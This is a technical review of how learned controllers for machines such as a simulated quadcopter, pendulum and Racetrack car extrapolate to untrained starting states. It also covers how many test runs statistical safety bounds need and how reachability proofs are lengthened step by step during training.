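The quadcopter had to rise or descend to a height of 1 metre and hover there. Razin and colleagues trained it from seven starts between 0.75 and 1.25 metres high, some of them 0.25 metres to one side, then tested it from five starts at a height of 0.5 metres. It began every run level and at rest, and each run lasted one second.

Like the pendulum, an untrained quadcopter falls, so it visits lower heights during training. Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation to lower starts as near-perfect for both machines, but their table of final states supports this less well for the quadcopter. The last column below shows results for a second controller, which they trained to fail from these starts.

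| Sideways position at the start | Final height, ordinary controller | Final vertical speed, ordinary controller | Final height, controller trained to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 1.00 m | 0.01 m/s | −0.01 m |
| 0.25 m along *x* | 1.02 m | −0.03 m/s | 0.00 m |
| 0.25 m along *y* | 1.04 m | −0.06 m/s | 0.00 m |
| −0.25 m along *x* | 0.50 m | −3.19 m/s | −0.02 m |
| −0.25 m along *y* | 0.88 m | −0.05 m/s | −0.04 m |

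The ordinary controller did well from three starts and fairly well from a fourth. From the fifth, the quadcopter ended back at its initial height, tilted by about 41 degrees and falling at more than 3 metres per second. At that speed it would fall its last half metre in about 0.16 seconds. The mirror-image start, 0.25 metres to the other side, gave one of the best results.

"Near-perfect" refers to the average cost over the five starts, relative to the cost of the controller trained to fail. One bad run has a limited effect on this average. The cost also gives squared speed only a hundredth of the weight of squared distance, so a quadcopter falling fast near the target scores well. An advancement test that used this score could pass a controller that was about to crash.

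A second experiment kept the same seven training starts and added five test starts at 0.25 metres. The results got worse with distance. The quadcopter was falling at 1.4 to 3.1 metres per second at the end of all five runs from the lower starts. In one of these runs, it ended at 0.95 metres, close to the target height, but was tilted by more than 60 degrees and falling at about 3 metres per second.

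The second experiment also used a newly trained controller, and this changed which starts at 0.5 metres went wrong. The start that had ended in a fast fall now ended at 0.91 metres. Its mirror image, which had gone well before, ended at 0.64 metres, moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second. Both controllers had trained from the same seven starts, so the difference came from the training runs. A success from an untrained start is therefore evidence about one trained network, and retraining from the same starts may not reproduce it.

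In a third experiment, the training starts were 0.5 metres to each side at a height of 0.5 metres, plus one at the target. The test starts lay along one horizontal line, from the centre out to 1.25 metres. All five runs ended within about 20 centimetres of the target, although a simple version of the theory predicts poor results far out to the side, because a falling quadcopter doesn't visit those positions. Razin and colleagues conclude that a list of the places visited is not a good enough measure of exploration for nonlinear machines.

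Again, position alone doesn't fully describe the quadcopter's behaviour. Its final speed was highest, at about 3.5 metres per second, in the run that began at the centre. That start is midway between the trained starts on either side, so being surrounded by trained starts does not automatically make a start safe.

### A controller trained to fail elsewhere

For each machine, Razin and colleagues deliberately built a controller that did not extrapolate, to show that good training scores do not guarantee extrapolation. They kept the usual cost for the trained starts and added a second cost, with a tenth of the weight, that rewarded reaching the wrong target from the untrained ones. The wrong target was hanging straight down for the pendulum and a height of zero for the quadcopter.

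From its two trained starts, the resulting pendulum controller finished at least as close to upright as the ordinary one, but from all five untrained starts it brought the pendulum to rest hanging down. The quadcopter controller reached heights of 1.00 to 1.01 metres from every trained start and descended to about zero from every untrained one. Its behaviour switched from climbing to descending somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75 metres, which a test from the trained starts would not reveal.

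Nobody would train a controller this way for use, and ordinary training did not produce such a controller in these experiments. Still, a network of the same size, with the same results from the same starts, can fail from every other start tested, so those results alone can't establish that a controller works elsewhere. Evidence that it does has to come from how training explored the state space, from tests at other starts, or from a proof.

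### Evidence from other machines

In their robustness experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed simulated walking and hopping machines for half a second and turned a swimming machine by up to 90 degrees. None of the controllers had experienced these disturbances in training, but those trained from diverse starts resisted them best. Simple linear controllers matched neural networks on most of the standard tasks and depended just as much on familiar states, so the brittleness did not require a large network. However, Reda and colleagues found that wider starts slow learning.

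*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliar state: states that the machine could reach but the trained controller normally avoids, and valid states that no sequence of actions from the usual start could produce. The paper studies a network that plays Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding enemies.

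To produce states of the first kind, they had the network take over a game begun by a person or another network, or interrupted its play with 10 or 20 random actions. For the second kind, they edited the game itself, which caused the worst failures. In one case, filling in a single segment before play began cut the score by a factor of ten, although it left the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The network often barely moved after such edits, or when the player began in an unusual place. These games were still quite playable, since networks trained on them reached 77 and 90 per cent of the normal score.

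The network predicted its future score in every state, but its predictions were always too high from both kinds of unfamiliar state, so they were no use as a warning. Of the changes Witty and colleagues tried, starting each training episode with 50 random actions helped most. It nearly doubled the score from states taken from human games and from the edited games.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) develops the same idea into a method called Explore-Go. Each training episode begins with a random-length period of exploration that ignores the reward, and the state where exploration ends becomes the starting state. Another paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), argues that this can help even in states that training can't reach. For example, a network that always sees one background colour when the right move is down may learn to respond to the colour, and training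 from more states breaks that correlation.

Two recent robot-arm controllers perform similarly on standard tasks but very differently when the arm starts in a different position. The benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters a standard set of simulated arm tasks, for example by changing the arm's initial position, and reports that such changes lead to errors in the arm's path and final position. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a controller that takes camera images and written instructions succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks but only 60.77 per cent of those with altered arm positions. Altered lighting reduced its success rate only slightly, to 94.92 per cent. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports success rates of 98.2 per cent on the standard tasks and 96.2 per cent with altered arm positions.

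These two controllers score less than two percentage points apart on the standard tasks, but about 35 points apart with altered arm positions. Because they differ in both design and training, the comparison can't identify the cause of the gap. It shows that a sharp drop is avoidable and that the standard score doesn't predict it.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. One controller began with a single human demonstration and improved by trial and error, while another copied 50 human demonstrations. They did about equally well under the usual conditions, but the first was less robust when positions shifted. The researchers then trained a network of the second controller's type on 50 successful runs by the first. This network did even worse than the first controller, so the type of network was not the problem. The human demonstrations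 covered a wider region of states, although the researchers think the way people move may also have helped.

### Choosing the next starts in a curriculum

A curriculum usually moves outwards from the goal. In the two-dimensional example, it might widen the starts from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (10, 0). The controller would pass every test but learn nothing about *e*₂. Adding a single start at (0, 0.1) would leave only one perfect controller, because the starts would span both directions. Training would correct the controller slowly in the new direction, since a start a tenth as far out adds only a hundredth as much to the cost.

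Some tests of extrapolation have the same weakness. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) multiplied each starting state by a constant to move it outside the training range. In a linear system with a linear controller, this only scales the whole run by that constant, so the test would not reveal a missing direction. In a nonlinear system, it can reveal other faults, but the starting state's proportions stay the same.

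*Latent Linear Quadratic Regulator for Robotic Control Tasks* (2024) changed both distance and direction. Its task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. In training, the cart started between −1 and 1 with the pole exactly upright. In the test, the cart started at 1.2 with the pole tilted by 0.1, and a controller trained to copy an expert failed. The cart was only slightly outside its training range, whereas no training start included any tilt. Because both changed at once, the test doesn't show which change caused the failure.

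The quadcopter's training starts had a similar gap. They varied only its position, which accounts for three of its twelve state variables, and always had it level and at rest. Lowering the next starts by another 25 centimetres would widen the range of heights, while starting with a 10-degree roll, or already rotating, would vary a state variable that had been fixed. The quadcopter does tilt during training as it falls and corrects itself, but this covers only the combinations of tilt, speed and height that occur along the way.

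This accidental coverage tends to shrink as the controller improves. In the shift system, training reaches *e*₂ because the untrained controller fails to stop the state at *e*₁. Suppose an earlier stage had produced a controller that cancels *e*₁ and does nothing elsewhere. Every episode from *e*₁ would then end after one step, all slopes would be zero, and the controller would never learn about the other directions. A curriculum that starts each stage with a competent controller may therefore need to deliberately create the variety that early failures once supplied.

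The untrained network matters too, because it produces the first training data. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) found in a simplified model that a single untrained network tends to move the state steadily in one direction, while drawing a new random network at every step makes the state wander. This choice could affect which directions training explores before the controller starts to improve.

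Two recent papers give reasons to doubt distance from the goal as a guide. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an example with four possible starts, each with a sign the agent must learn to follow. An agent trained from starts A and B learns both signs, so it also succeeds from C and D, which are farther from the goal. An agent trained from A and C never encounters the "move left" sign, so it fails from B and D. Both training sets contain two starts, but the one that includes a more distant start gives the worse result.

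*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) compared several ways of choosing starts from demonstrations. One favoured states near the goal early in training and spread out later, much like a reverse curriculum. It learned far more slowly and produced a less robust controller than a method that used estimates of how safe each state was. Choosing starts evenly from the demonstrations also did badly, so variety alone was not enough.

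For a linear machine, an engineer could record every state visited in training and calculate which directions those states don't cover. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) proves a related guarantee for software that infers an expert's cost function from the expert's actions. In one version of the problem, the software predicts the expert's first action exactly at every state that is a combination of the observed ones.

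No such guarantee covers the pendulum or the quadcopter. A record of visited states can still help in choosing new starts, such as one with a roll rate that has never occurred at low height. But the quadcopter did well from some positions it had probably never visited and badly from one between its trained starts, so neither gaps nor full coverage in the record proves how the controller will perform. The reverse curriculum's filter uses only success rates, so it doesn't check for these gaps.

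## Statistical testing between training stages

Testing a learned controller on randomly drawn starting states can put an upper limit on how often it fails, but the limit applies only to the distribution those states were drawn from. A short calculation gives the number of test runs needed.

### How many runs without a failure

Suppose a frozen controller fails with probability *p* when it begins from a randomly drawn start. Then *N* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 or more, this is at most 0.999ᴺ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs enough runs to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

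$$0.999^N \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2$$

The test therefore requires 2,995 runs with no failures. For other small failure rates, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the target rate.

The 95 per cent means that a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs or more often has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A controller that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested controllers are bad.

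Good controllers often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. Allowing one failure and extending the test to about 4,740 runs reduces its chance of failing the test to 8 per cent at the same confidence level. The engineer has to choose this version in advance. Repeating the shorter test until a controller passes would invalidate the result, because a controller with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

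The runs must also be independent, so each one needs a newly drawn starting state. A simulated pendulum without random disturbances does the same thing every time it starts from the same state, so running it 30 times from each of 100 states gives only 100 distinct results.

### Racetrack and the archive of starts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes RARE, a training method that regularly pauses to test the controller. The main benchmark is Racetrack, in which a car on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the controller can change the car's speed by one unit in each direction, but the command fails 25 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the map. In a second benchmark, MiniGrid, the controller must open a door and avoid randomly moving obstacles.

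The tests use deep statistical model checking. The network chooses every action in a mathematical model of the task, and a program runs the model many times from one state to estimate how often the car reaches the goal. The program doesn't have to analyse the network's internal calculations, but *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that it needs a formal model that a computer can run.

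Training and testing alternate as follows.

1. Start each training episode from one of the task's own initial states or from an archive of states that the car visited earlier.
2. Add newly visited states to the archive if the network predicts their value poorly or if they are unfamiliar.
3. After every 10,000 episodes, cut the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another.
4. Estimate the success rate from every initial state and every archived state.
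5. For each state, subtract this estimate from the best success rate measured nearby in earlier rounds. If there is no earlier measurement, use 100 per cent as the best. The difference is the estimated regret.
6. Make states with high regret more likely starts for the next 10,000 episodes.

In a variant of the method, the network learns more often from stored episodes that began in high-regret states, but the test results don't affect where new episodes start.

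Regret directs training towards starts where the controller can still improve. Suppose the controller succeeds 38 per cent of the time from a start beside a narrow gap, where its best earlier result was 40 per cent, and 60 per cent of the time from an open stretch, where its best was 90 per cent. It fails more often from the first start, but the regret there is only 2 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second. Gros and colleagues built a map with narrow passages where even a perfect controller would sometimes crash. Without the regret estimate, training spent too much time on those passages.

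The estimate compares the controller only with the best result from its own training run, so it can understate regret. If the controller succeeded 10 per cent of the time from a start in every round, its estimated regret there would be zero after the first round, even if a better controller could succeed 90 per cent of the time. A minimum priority keeps such starts in use, but training no longer concentrates on them.

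On one example map, a standard learning algorithm reached the goal with probability 0.50, an exploration method called Go-Explore with 0.65, and RARE with 0.74. RARE also did better on two complicated maps, but about the same as the standard methods on a third. In MiniGrid, the standard methods never found the goal. These comparisons average only the training runs that learned to reach the goal, so they don't show how often training fails completely.

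### What each estimate guarantees

The guarantee in RARE concerns one frozen network and one starting state:

$$P(\text{error} > \varepsilon) < \kappa$$

The error is the difference between the estimated and true success rates, and κ is the allowed probability that it exceeds ε. Gros and colleagues set κ to 0.05 throughout. For success rates, they set ε to 0.05 during training and 0.01 in the final evaluation. Scherer (2025), in *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, explains that the number of simulations comes from a standard statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality, one such bound, requires 738 runs per start during training and 18,445 in the final evaluation.

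With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the estimate can't distinguish a controller that never fails from one that fails 4 per cent of the time. Even the final tolerance of 1 percentage point is ten times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each start separately. On the smallest map the program keeps 127 archived states, so up to six estimates per round, on average, could be off by more than the tolerance. For 95 per cent confidence that all 127 are within 5 points, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,707 runs per start. Such errors matter little when the estimates only guide training, but they would be a problem if someone used the lowest of the 127 estimates as a safety limit.

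The archive also covers a tiny part of the state space. The three Racetrack maps have up to about 100,000, 155,000 and 299,000 states, and their archives hold 127, 151 and 292 of them, or roughly one in a thousand. In MiniGrid, the archive holds 17 of about 30 billion states. The guarantee doesn't extend from an archived state to its neighbours.

An earlier version of the method, in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), divided the initial states into regions and tested one representative state from each. In its MiniGrid experiments, a region contained every initial state with the controller's figure in a given grid cell, regardless of which way the figure faced or where the six obstacles were. A representative with all the obstacles far away could therefore do well while another state in the same region led straight to a collision. The method still made performance more even across the Racetrack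 maps, reducing the variance of the score by up to about 40 per cent. However, the article reports the best of several training runs, so its results are likely to be better than those of a typical run.

Statistical model checking also works for machines with continuous motion. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) applied it to a car that must climb a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system. Scherer, in a bachelor's thesis, adapted RARE to simulated robots with continuous controls. The adapted version often raised the average survival probability or made results more consistent, but the improvement depended on the robot, the task and the reward.

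Training in RARE lasts for 100,000 episodes on Racetrack and 40,000 in MiniGrid, and a poor evaluation changes only which states the program emphasises next. RARE therefore has no test that training must pass before advancing, although an engineer could add one by requiring a minimum success rate before a new group of starts enters the archive.

### A safety bound from 1,000 runs

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use test runs both to bound the failure rate and to choose additional starting conditions for training. They tried the method on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and on Ant, a four-legged robot. Both controllers received images instead of exact positions and speeds.

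The first phase trains the controller for 100,000 episodes with an ordinary algorithm. Meanwhile, a second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. Similar-looking states get similar lists, so the program can look for new states near known ones.

The program then records 1,000 runs of the controller and labels each one safe or unsafe. Because each label applies to a whole run, it can reflect rules that can't be checked from a single state, such as a limit on average speed. The program uses these labels to fit two barrier certificates, functions that are meant to be zero or positive at safe states and negative elsewhere. One marks a cautious safe region, and the other marks a less cautious one that contains it. Prashant and Easwaran call the states between the two boundaries "tentatively unsafe".

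The second phase trains the controller to handle the tentatively unsafe states. The program finds these states in the recorded runs, adds close neighbours and looks up which initial states led to them. Training continues from those initial states for another 100,000 episodes, and then the program calculates new bounds. If the simulator can begin in any state, an expert can instead start the controller in the tentatively unsafe states.

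The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking the safety rule, averaged over several training runs.

| Training in the second phase | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| None (result of the first phase) | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| Starts that lead to tentatively unsafe states | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |
| More ordinary training | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Random noise in the machine's motion | 12% to 51% | 12% to 51% |
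| Curriculum with adversarial disturbances | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |

Further ordinary training left the upper bounds on the failure rate about as high as before, while training from the chosen starts cut them by more than half. The adversarial curriculum did nearly as well on CartPole. But even the best upper bounds, 15 and 18 per cent, are at least 150 times a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

### The wording and assumptions of the bound

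Prashant and Easwaran state the cautious version of the guarantee as a promise that runs "violate the safety constraints with less than *ε*₁ probability", with confidence *δ*. Their formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$P\big(B_1(z) > 0 \;\big|\; P(\text{violation}) > \varepsilon_1\big) < \delta$$

Here *z* is a compressed state and *B*₁ is the cautious certificate. If runs break the rule more often than *ε*₁, the chance that the certificate marks their states as safe is less than *δ*. *δ* is therefore the permitted chance of error, although the paper calls it the confidence. In the experiments *δ* is 0.001, which corresponds to 99.9 per cent confidence.

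The statistical basis is a theorem from scenario optimisation, a method for choosing parameters that satisfy a sample of constraints. For *k* violations in *N* runs and *d* fitted parameters, it requires

$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta$$

With no violations and one parameter, this reduces to (1 − *ε*)ᴺ ≤ *δ*, the zero-failure test. Each additional parameter requires more runs, because the program fits the parameters to the same runs that support the bound. Showing a violation rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, with no violations, takes 2,995 runs for one parameter, about 4,740 for two and about 17,000 for eleven.

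The bounds in the table come from a shorter formula that the paper derives from this theorem. As printed, the formula gives a bound of zero for one parameter and no violations, but no finite number of runs could establish a zero bound. For two parameters and 1,000 runs without a violation, the formula gives 0.47 per cent, while the theorem gives 0.92 per cent. The published upper bounds may therefore be too low.

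The guarantee also rests on three stated assumptions, one of which is that "all initial states exhibit safe behaviour". An engineer who wants to widen the starting conditions runs the test to find out whether the new initial states are safe, so this assumes the answer. Prashant and Easwaran reply that the designer can remove an unsafe initial state from the distribution, but then the bound no longer covers that state. They also assume that the cautious region lies inside the generous one.

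The remaining assumption is that the runs sampled from each initial state are representative of those in deployment. The paper calls this assumption trivial, but it rules out any difference between the simulator and the real machine. It also applies to only one version of the controller, so the program has to collect new runs after the second phase.

### Ten stages and a changing network

A curriculum with ten stages has ten tests, and each could pass a bad controller by luck. If every test has a 5 per cent chance of doing so and the results are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the tests. Each one may then pass a bad controller only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the number of runs without failure rises to

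$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.005}{\ln 0.999} \approx 5295.7$$

or 5,296 per stage. The ten chances of error add up to at most 5 per cent, even if the results are not independent. Ten times as many claims therefore need less than twice as many runs per test.

Even with the correction, the engineer has to repeat earlier tests after each round of training, because training changes the network. After ten stages, each of the ten results is valid for a different network, and only the last applies to the controller that will be deployed.

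To make all ten claims about the final controller, the engineer has to run ten tests on it, which takes 52,960 runs. If the machine is already operating while training continues, the engineer has to test each new version on every stage reached so far, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tests. For all 55 claims to hold jointly with 95 per cent confidence, each test needs 7,000 runs, or 385,000 in total. At one second per run, this would take about four and a half days on a single processor. A real robot that needed a minute per run would take about 50 hours to complete one basic test of 2,995 runs.

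Testing a controller from the starts that shaped its curriculum causes another error. Suppose a program finds 200 starts from which the controller fails, trains it until it succeeds from all of them, and reports 200 successes out of 200. The report is accurate for those starts but doesn't estimate the failure rate from any others. The zero-failure calculation assumes that the engineer froze the controller before drawing the starts at random, but here the program selected the starts first and then trained the controller on them. The quadcopter controller that Razin and colleagues trained to fail from other starts would succeed from every start in such a test.

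The archive would be a poor test set even without further training, because it over-represents unfamiliar states and states whose value the network predicts badly. The controller's success rate on the archive could therefore be well below its rate in ordinary use, or well above it after training has concentrated on those states.

Reusing starting states in the final evaluation is harmless when they include every possible start. The example Racetrack map has only two starting cells, so the final evaluation can use both. Each run still needs new random numbers, which determine when commands fail and so make runs from the same cell differ.

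Choosing among saved versions of a controller can cause the same error in a less obvious way. If an engineer saves 20 versions during training, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and tests each on its own set of 2,995 runs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The engineer can use these results to pick a version, but then has to either test it again on new starts or apply the correction to all 20 tests.

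### When service differs from the test

A test result can carry over to another start distribution if the two overlap enough. Let *f*(*s*) be the controller's probability of failure from start *s*, *t*(*s*) the probability of drawing that start in the test, and *d*(*s*) its probability in service. If *d*(*s*) is never more than *c* times *t*(*s*), then

$$F_{\text{service}} = \sum_s f(s)\,d(s) \;\le\; c\sum_s f(s)\,t(s) = c\,F_{\text{test}}$$

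For continuous states, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. With *c* = 10, a test bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes a service bound of 1 in 100. A service bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires a test bound of 1 in 10,000, which takes 29,956 runs without failure.

This applies even when service is easier than the test. Suppose the engineer tests the pendulum at rest from angles spread evenly between −50 and 50 degrees, but in service it always begins within 5 degrees of upright. Each of those small angles is ten times as likely in service as in the test, so the bound rises to 1 in 100. The run count gives about the same bound, because only about 300 of the 2,995 test runs began within 5 degrees, and 300 runs without failure support a bound of about 1 in 100. A pass at a wide stage therefore can't replace a retest at a narrow one.

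The factor *c* grows quickly when several variables change. If a quadcopter in service uses only half the tested range of each of its twelve state variables, with starts spread evenly in both cases, then *c* is 2¹², or 4,096. A test bound of 1 in 1,000 would become an uninformative bound of more than 100 per cent.

If service includes starts to which the test gave no probability, *c* is infinite. The controller could fail from every one of them without affecting the test result. An engineer who knows that these starts make up at most a share *w* of service can add that share to the bound:

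$$F_{\text{service}} \le c\,F_{\text{test}} + w$$

where *c* now covers only the starts that the test could draw. If 2 per cent of service starts lie outside the test distribution, the bound can't fall below 2 per cent, however many runs the engineer adds. The pendulum test above began every run at rest, so it gave no probability to any start in motion. If the pendulum in service always has some initial speed, *w* is 100 per cent and the test gives no bound at all.

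The argument still holds if the frequency of each start changes, but not if what happens after a start changes. A heavier pendulum, for example, has a different *f*(*s*). If the test also draws the mass at random, the mass becomes part of *s*, and the same calculation covers a change in the distribution of masses, as long as they stay within the tested range.

### Searching for failures

Random testing is inefficient at finding rare failures. If a controller fails only in a region containing 1 in 100,000 starts, a test of 2,995 runs has a 3 per cent chance of hitting it. Falsification searches for such regions with an optimisation program that runs the controller, measures how close it came to failure, and uses the result to choose the next start.

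For the pendulum, the measure could be the largest angle in the run. Suppose that, from 30 degrees, outward speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 radian per second lead to largest angles of 30, 38 and 55 degrees (invented figures). The program would try higher speeds next and might find a fall within a few more runs. Each fall provides a counterexample, a state at which the controller fails. Engineers can train the controller on counterexamples or use them to repair a proof.

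Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences of disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, that make the controller fail. A second learning program chooses the disturbance at each step. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for using improbable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely failures. Without the penalty, it might find only failures in very improbable conditions, such as the quadcopter crashing in a hurricane.

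A search that finds no failure doesn't bound the failure rate, because the program didn't draw its starts from the service distribution. Falsification works best when the margin shrinks gradually near a failure, and learned controllers don't always behave that way. Razin and colleagues' quadcopter, for example, failed from one start but not from its mirror image. A program that follows shrinking margins could miss an isolated failure like this, and running it for longer might only mean searching the wrong region more thoroughly.

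Importance splitting directs a search towards failures and estimates their probability. It defines a series of increasingly dangerous levels and starts many new runs from the states where earlier runs reached each level. If one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of the runs started there reaches the second, and one in ten of the runs started from the second fails, the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Gros and colleagues relate the restarts in RARE to this method, but say that importance splitting requires knowledge of the state space that RARE doesn't need.

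An engineer can first search for starting states from which the controller fails, and use them in further training. Once training has stopped, the engineer freezes the controller and tests it from new, randomly drawn starts. It is still worth rerunning the controller from the earlier failure states as a separate check, because a controller that fails from any of them again isn't ready for the next stage, however well it does on average.

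## Controllers verified over a growing number of time steps

A proof that covers a whole region of starting states becomes harder to compute with each additional time step. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) used a curriculum that trained a controller to be provably safe for one step, then two, and so on, up to 80 in the easiest task. The region of starting states stayed the same throughout.

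### Pushing boxes of states forward

The reachable set after *k* steps contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, starting from anywhere in a given region. If none of the reachable sets up to step *K* contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for *K* steps from every start in the region. The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, encloses them in simpler shapes such as boxes.

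1. Put the starting states in a box by giving each state variable a lower and an upper limit.
2. Calculate limits on the actions that the controller can choose anywhere in the box.
3. Use both sets of limits to calculate a box that is sure to contain every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new box touches an unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

Any error in the limits makes a box too big, never too small, so a box may contain states that the machine could never reach. If no box contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe. If one does, either the controller is unsafe or the box is too big, and the verifier can't determine which.

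A one-variable example shows how quickly boxes can grow. Suppose the controller subtracts half of the state *x* at every step, so that *x* becomes *x* − 0.5*x*, and *x* starts between −1 and 1. After one step, the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets −1 to 1 for *x* and −0.5 to 0.5 for 0.5*x*, so it calculates a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for their difference. The value 1.5 is impossible because *x* would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

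| Steps | Largest true value of *x* | Largest value in one box | Largest value with 20 starting boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 2.9 |

One box is enough to prove that *x* stays below 2 for one step, and 20 boxes are enough to prove it for nine. Splitting helps, but every box still grows by half at each step, so each extra step needs about 1.5 times as many boxes.

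A verifier that records the action as −0.5*x*, instead of as a range, avoids the over-estimate because both terms then contain the same *x* and add to 0.5*x*. CROWN, a widely used method for neural networks, similarly finds two linear functions of the input, one that always lies below the network's output and one that always lies above it.

These linear bounds can't match a network exactly, because its neurons are nonlinear. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs from −1 to 1, the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so it is 0.5 too high at an input of 0. Such gaps build up from layer to layer, and each time step runs the network again, so a proof over ten steps has to cover a network ten times as deep.

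### Lengthening the proof during training

Wu's team also used a small neural network to model the machine's motion. The verifier uses this network, whose parameters are known exactly, in place of the machine.

1. Begin with a controller that an ordinary safe-learning method has already trained.
2. Split the starting region into boxes, mainly along the variables that appear in the safety rules, such as position and tilt.
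3. Calculate where each box can lead after *k* steps, and list the starting boxes that might lead to an unsafe state.
4. Retrain the controller on the listed boxes until none is left or a fixed number of attempts has run out.
5. Store the starting boxes that came close to an unsafe state at step *k*.
6. Go on to step *k* + 1, keeping the stored boxes in the training.

As in reverse curriculum generation, the store guards against forgetting, since the proof has to hold at every step up to the last.

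Training on boxes needs a penalty that shrinks as a box moves out of danger. For an obstacle between *a* and *b* and a box between *l* and *u*, the penalty is

$$C = \max(u-a,\,0)\cdot\max(b-l,\,0)$$

With an obstacle from 1 to 2 and a box from 0.4 to 1.3, *C* is 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48. If an update lowers the top of the box to 1.1, *C* falls to 0.16, and at 1 it is zero. Training can reduce *C* by making the controller steer further from the obstacle or behave in a way that lets the verifier compute a tighter box. Training therefore favours controllers that are easy to verify as well as safe. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also includes reachable sets in the training loss, so that verification happens during every training iteration.

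For long horizons, the program calculates the box at an intermediate step and starts again from there, so it never has to hold the whole deep network in memory. Wu and colleagues call this incremental verification. In their lane-following task, it cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one box from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds at a horizon of 20 steps, but made almost no difference at five steps. Starting again from a box loses information about how the variables depend on one another, which can loosen the later bounds. The team argues that the earlier bounds are usually tight by then, because the controller has already been trained on those steps.

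Under step 4, training moves on to the next stage when the attempts run out, even if some boxes remain unproved, so a controller can go through all *K* stages without a complete proof. After the last stage, the program freezes the controller, verifies it over the whole horizon and keeps the starting boxes that pass. It groups the remaining boxes by the rule the controller might break from them, such as avoiding the first obstacle, and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. This continues until every box has a controller with a proof. The process is not guaranteed to finish, since some starts may have no safe controller.

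In use, the machine looks up its starting state in a table and runs the matching controller for the whole episode. On the three-dimensional quadcopter, a single controller was verified for 74.7 per cent of the starting region, and several controllers together covered all of it.

### Results on five simulated tasks

The five baseline methods discourage unsafe behaviour in training but don't aim for a proof. "Proved steps" in the table means steps proved for the whole starting region, and each baseline column gives the best result of the five.

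| Task | State variables | Proved steps | Proved steps, baselines | Reward | Reward, baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadcopter in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadcopter in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

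The proof came with a large loss of reward in lane following, where the controller earned little more than half as much as the best baseline. On the three-dimensional quadcopter the reward was about 16 per cent lower, and on the other tasks the difference was small.

A baseline can stay safe in tests for more steps than the verifier can prove. Among fixed obstacles, one baseline stayed safe for 50 steps from 99.3 per cent of sampled starts, but the verifier couldn't prove safety for 50 steps from any of its starting boxes. Much of the gap in proved steps between controllers therefore reflects how tightly the verifier can bound each one.

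The team also ran its controllers for full episodes of 500 steps from ten million sampled starts in each task, and no run broke a safety rule. If the starts were independent random draws, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence. The baselines were less reliable, although in lane following they were safe from more than 99.9 per cent of starts.

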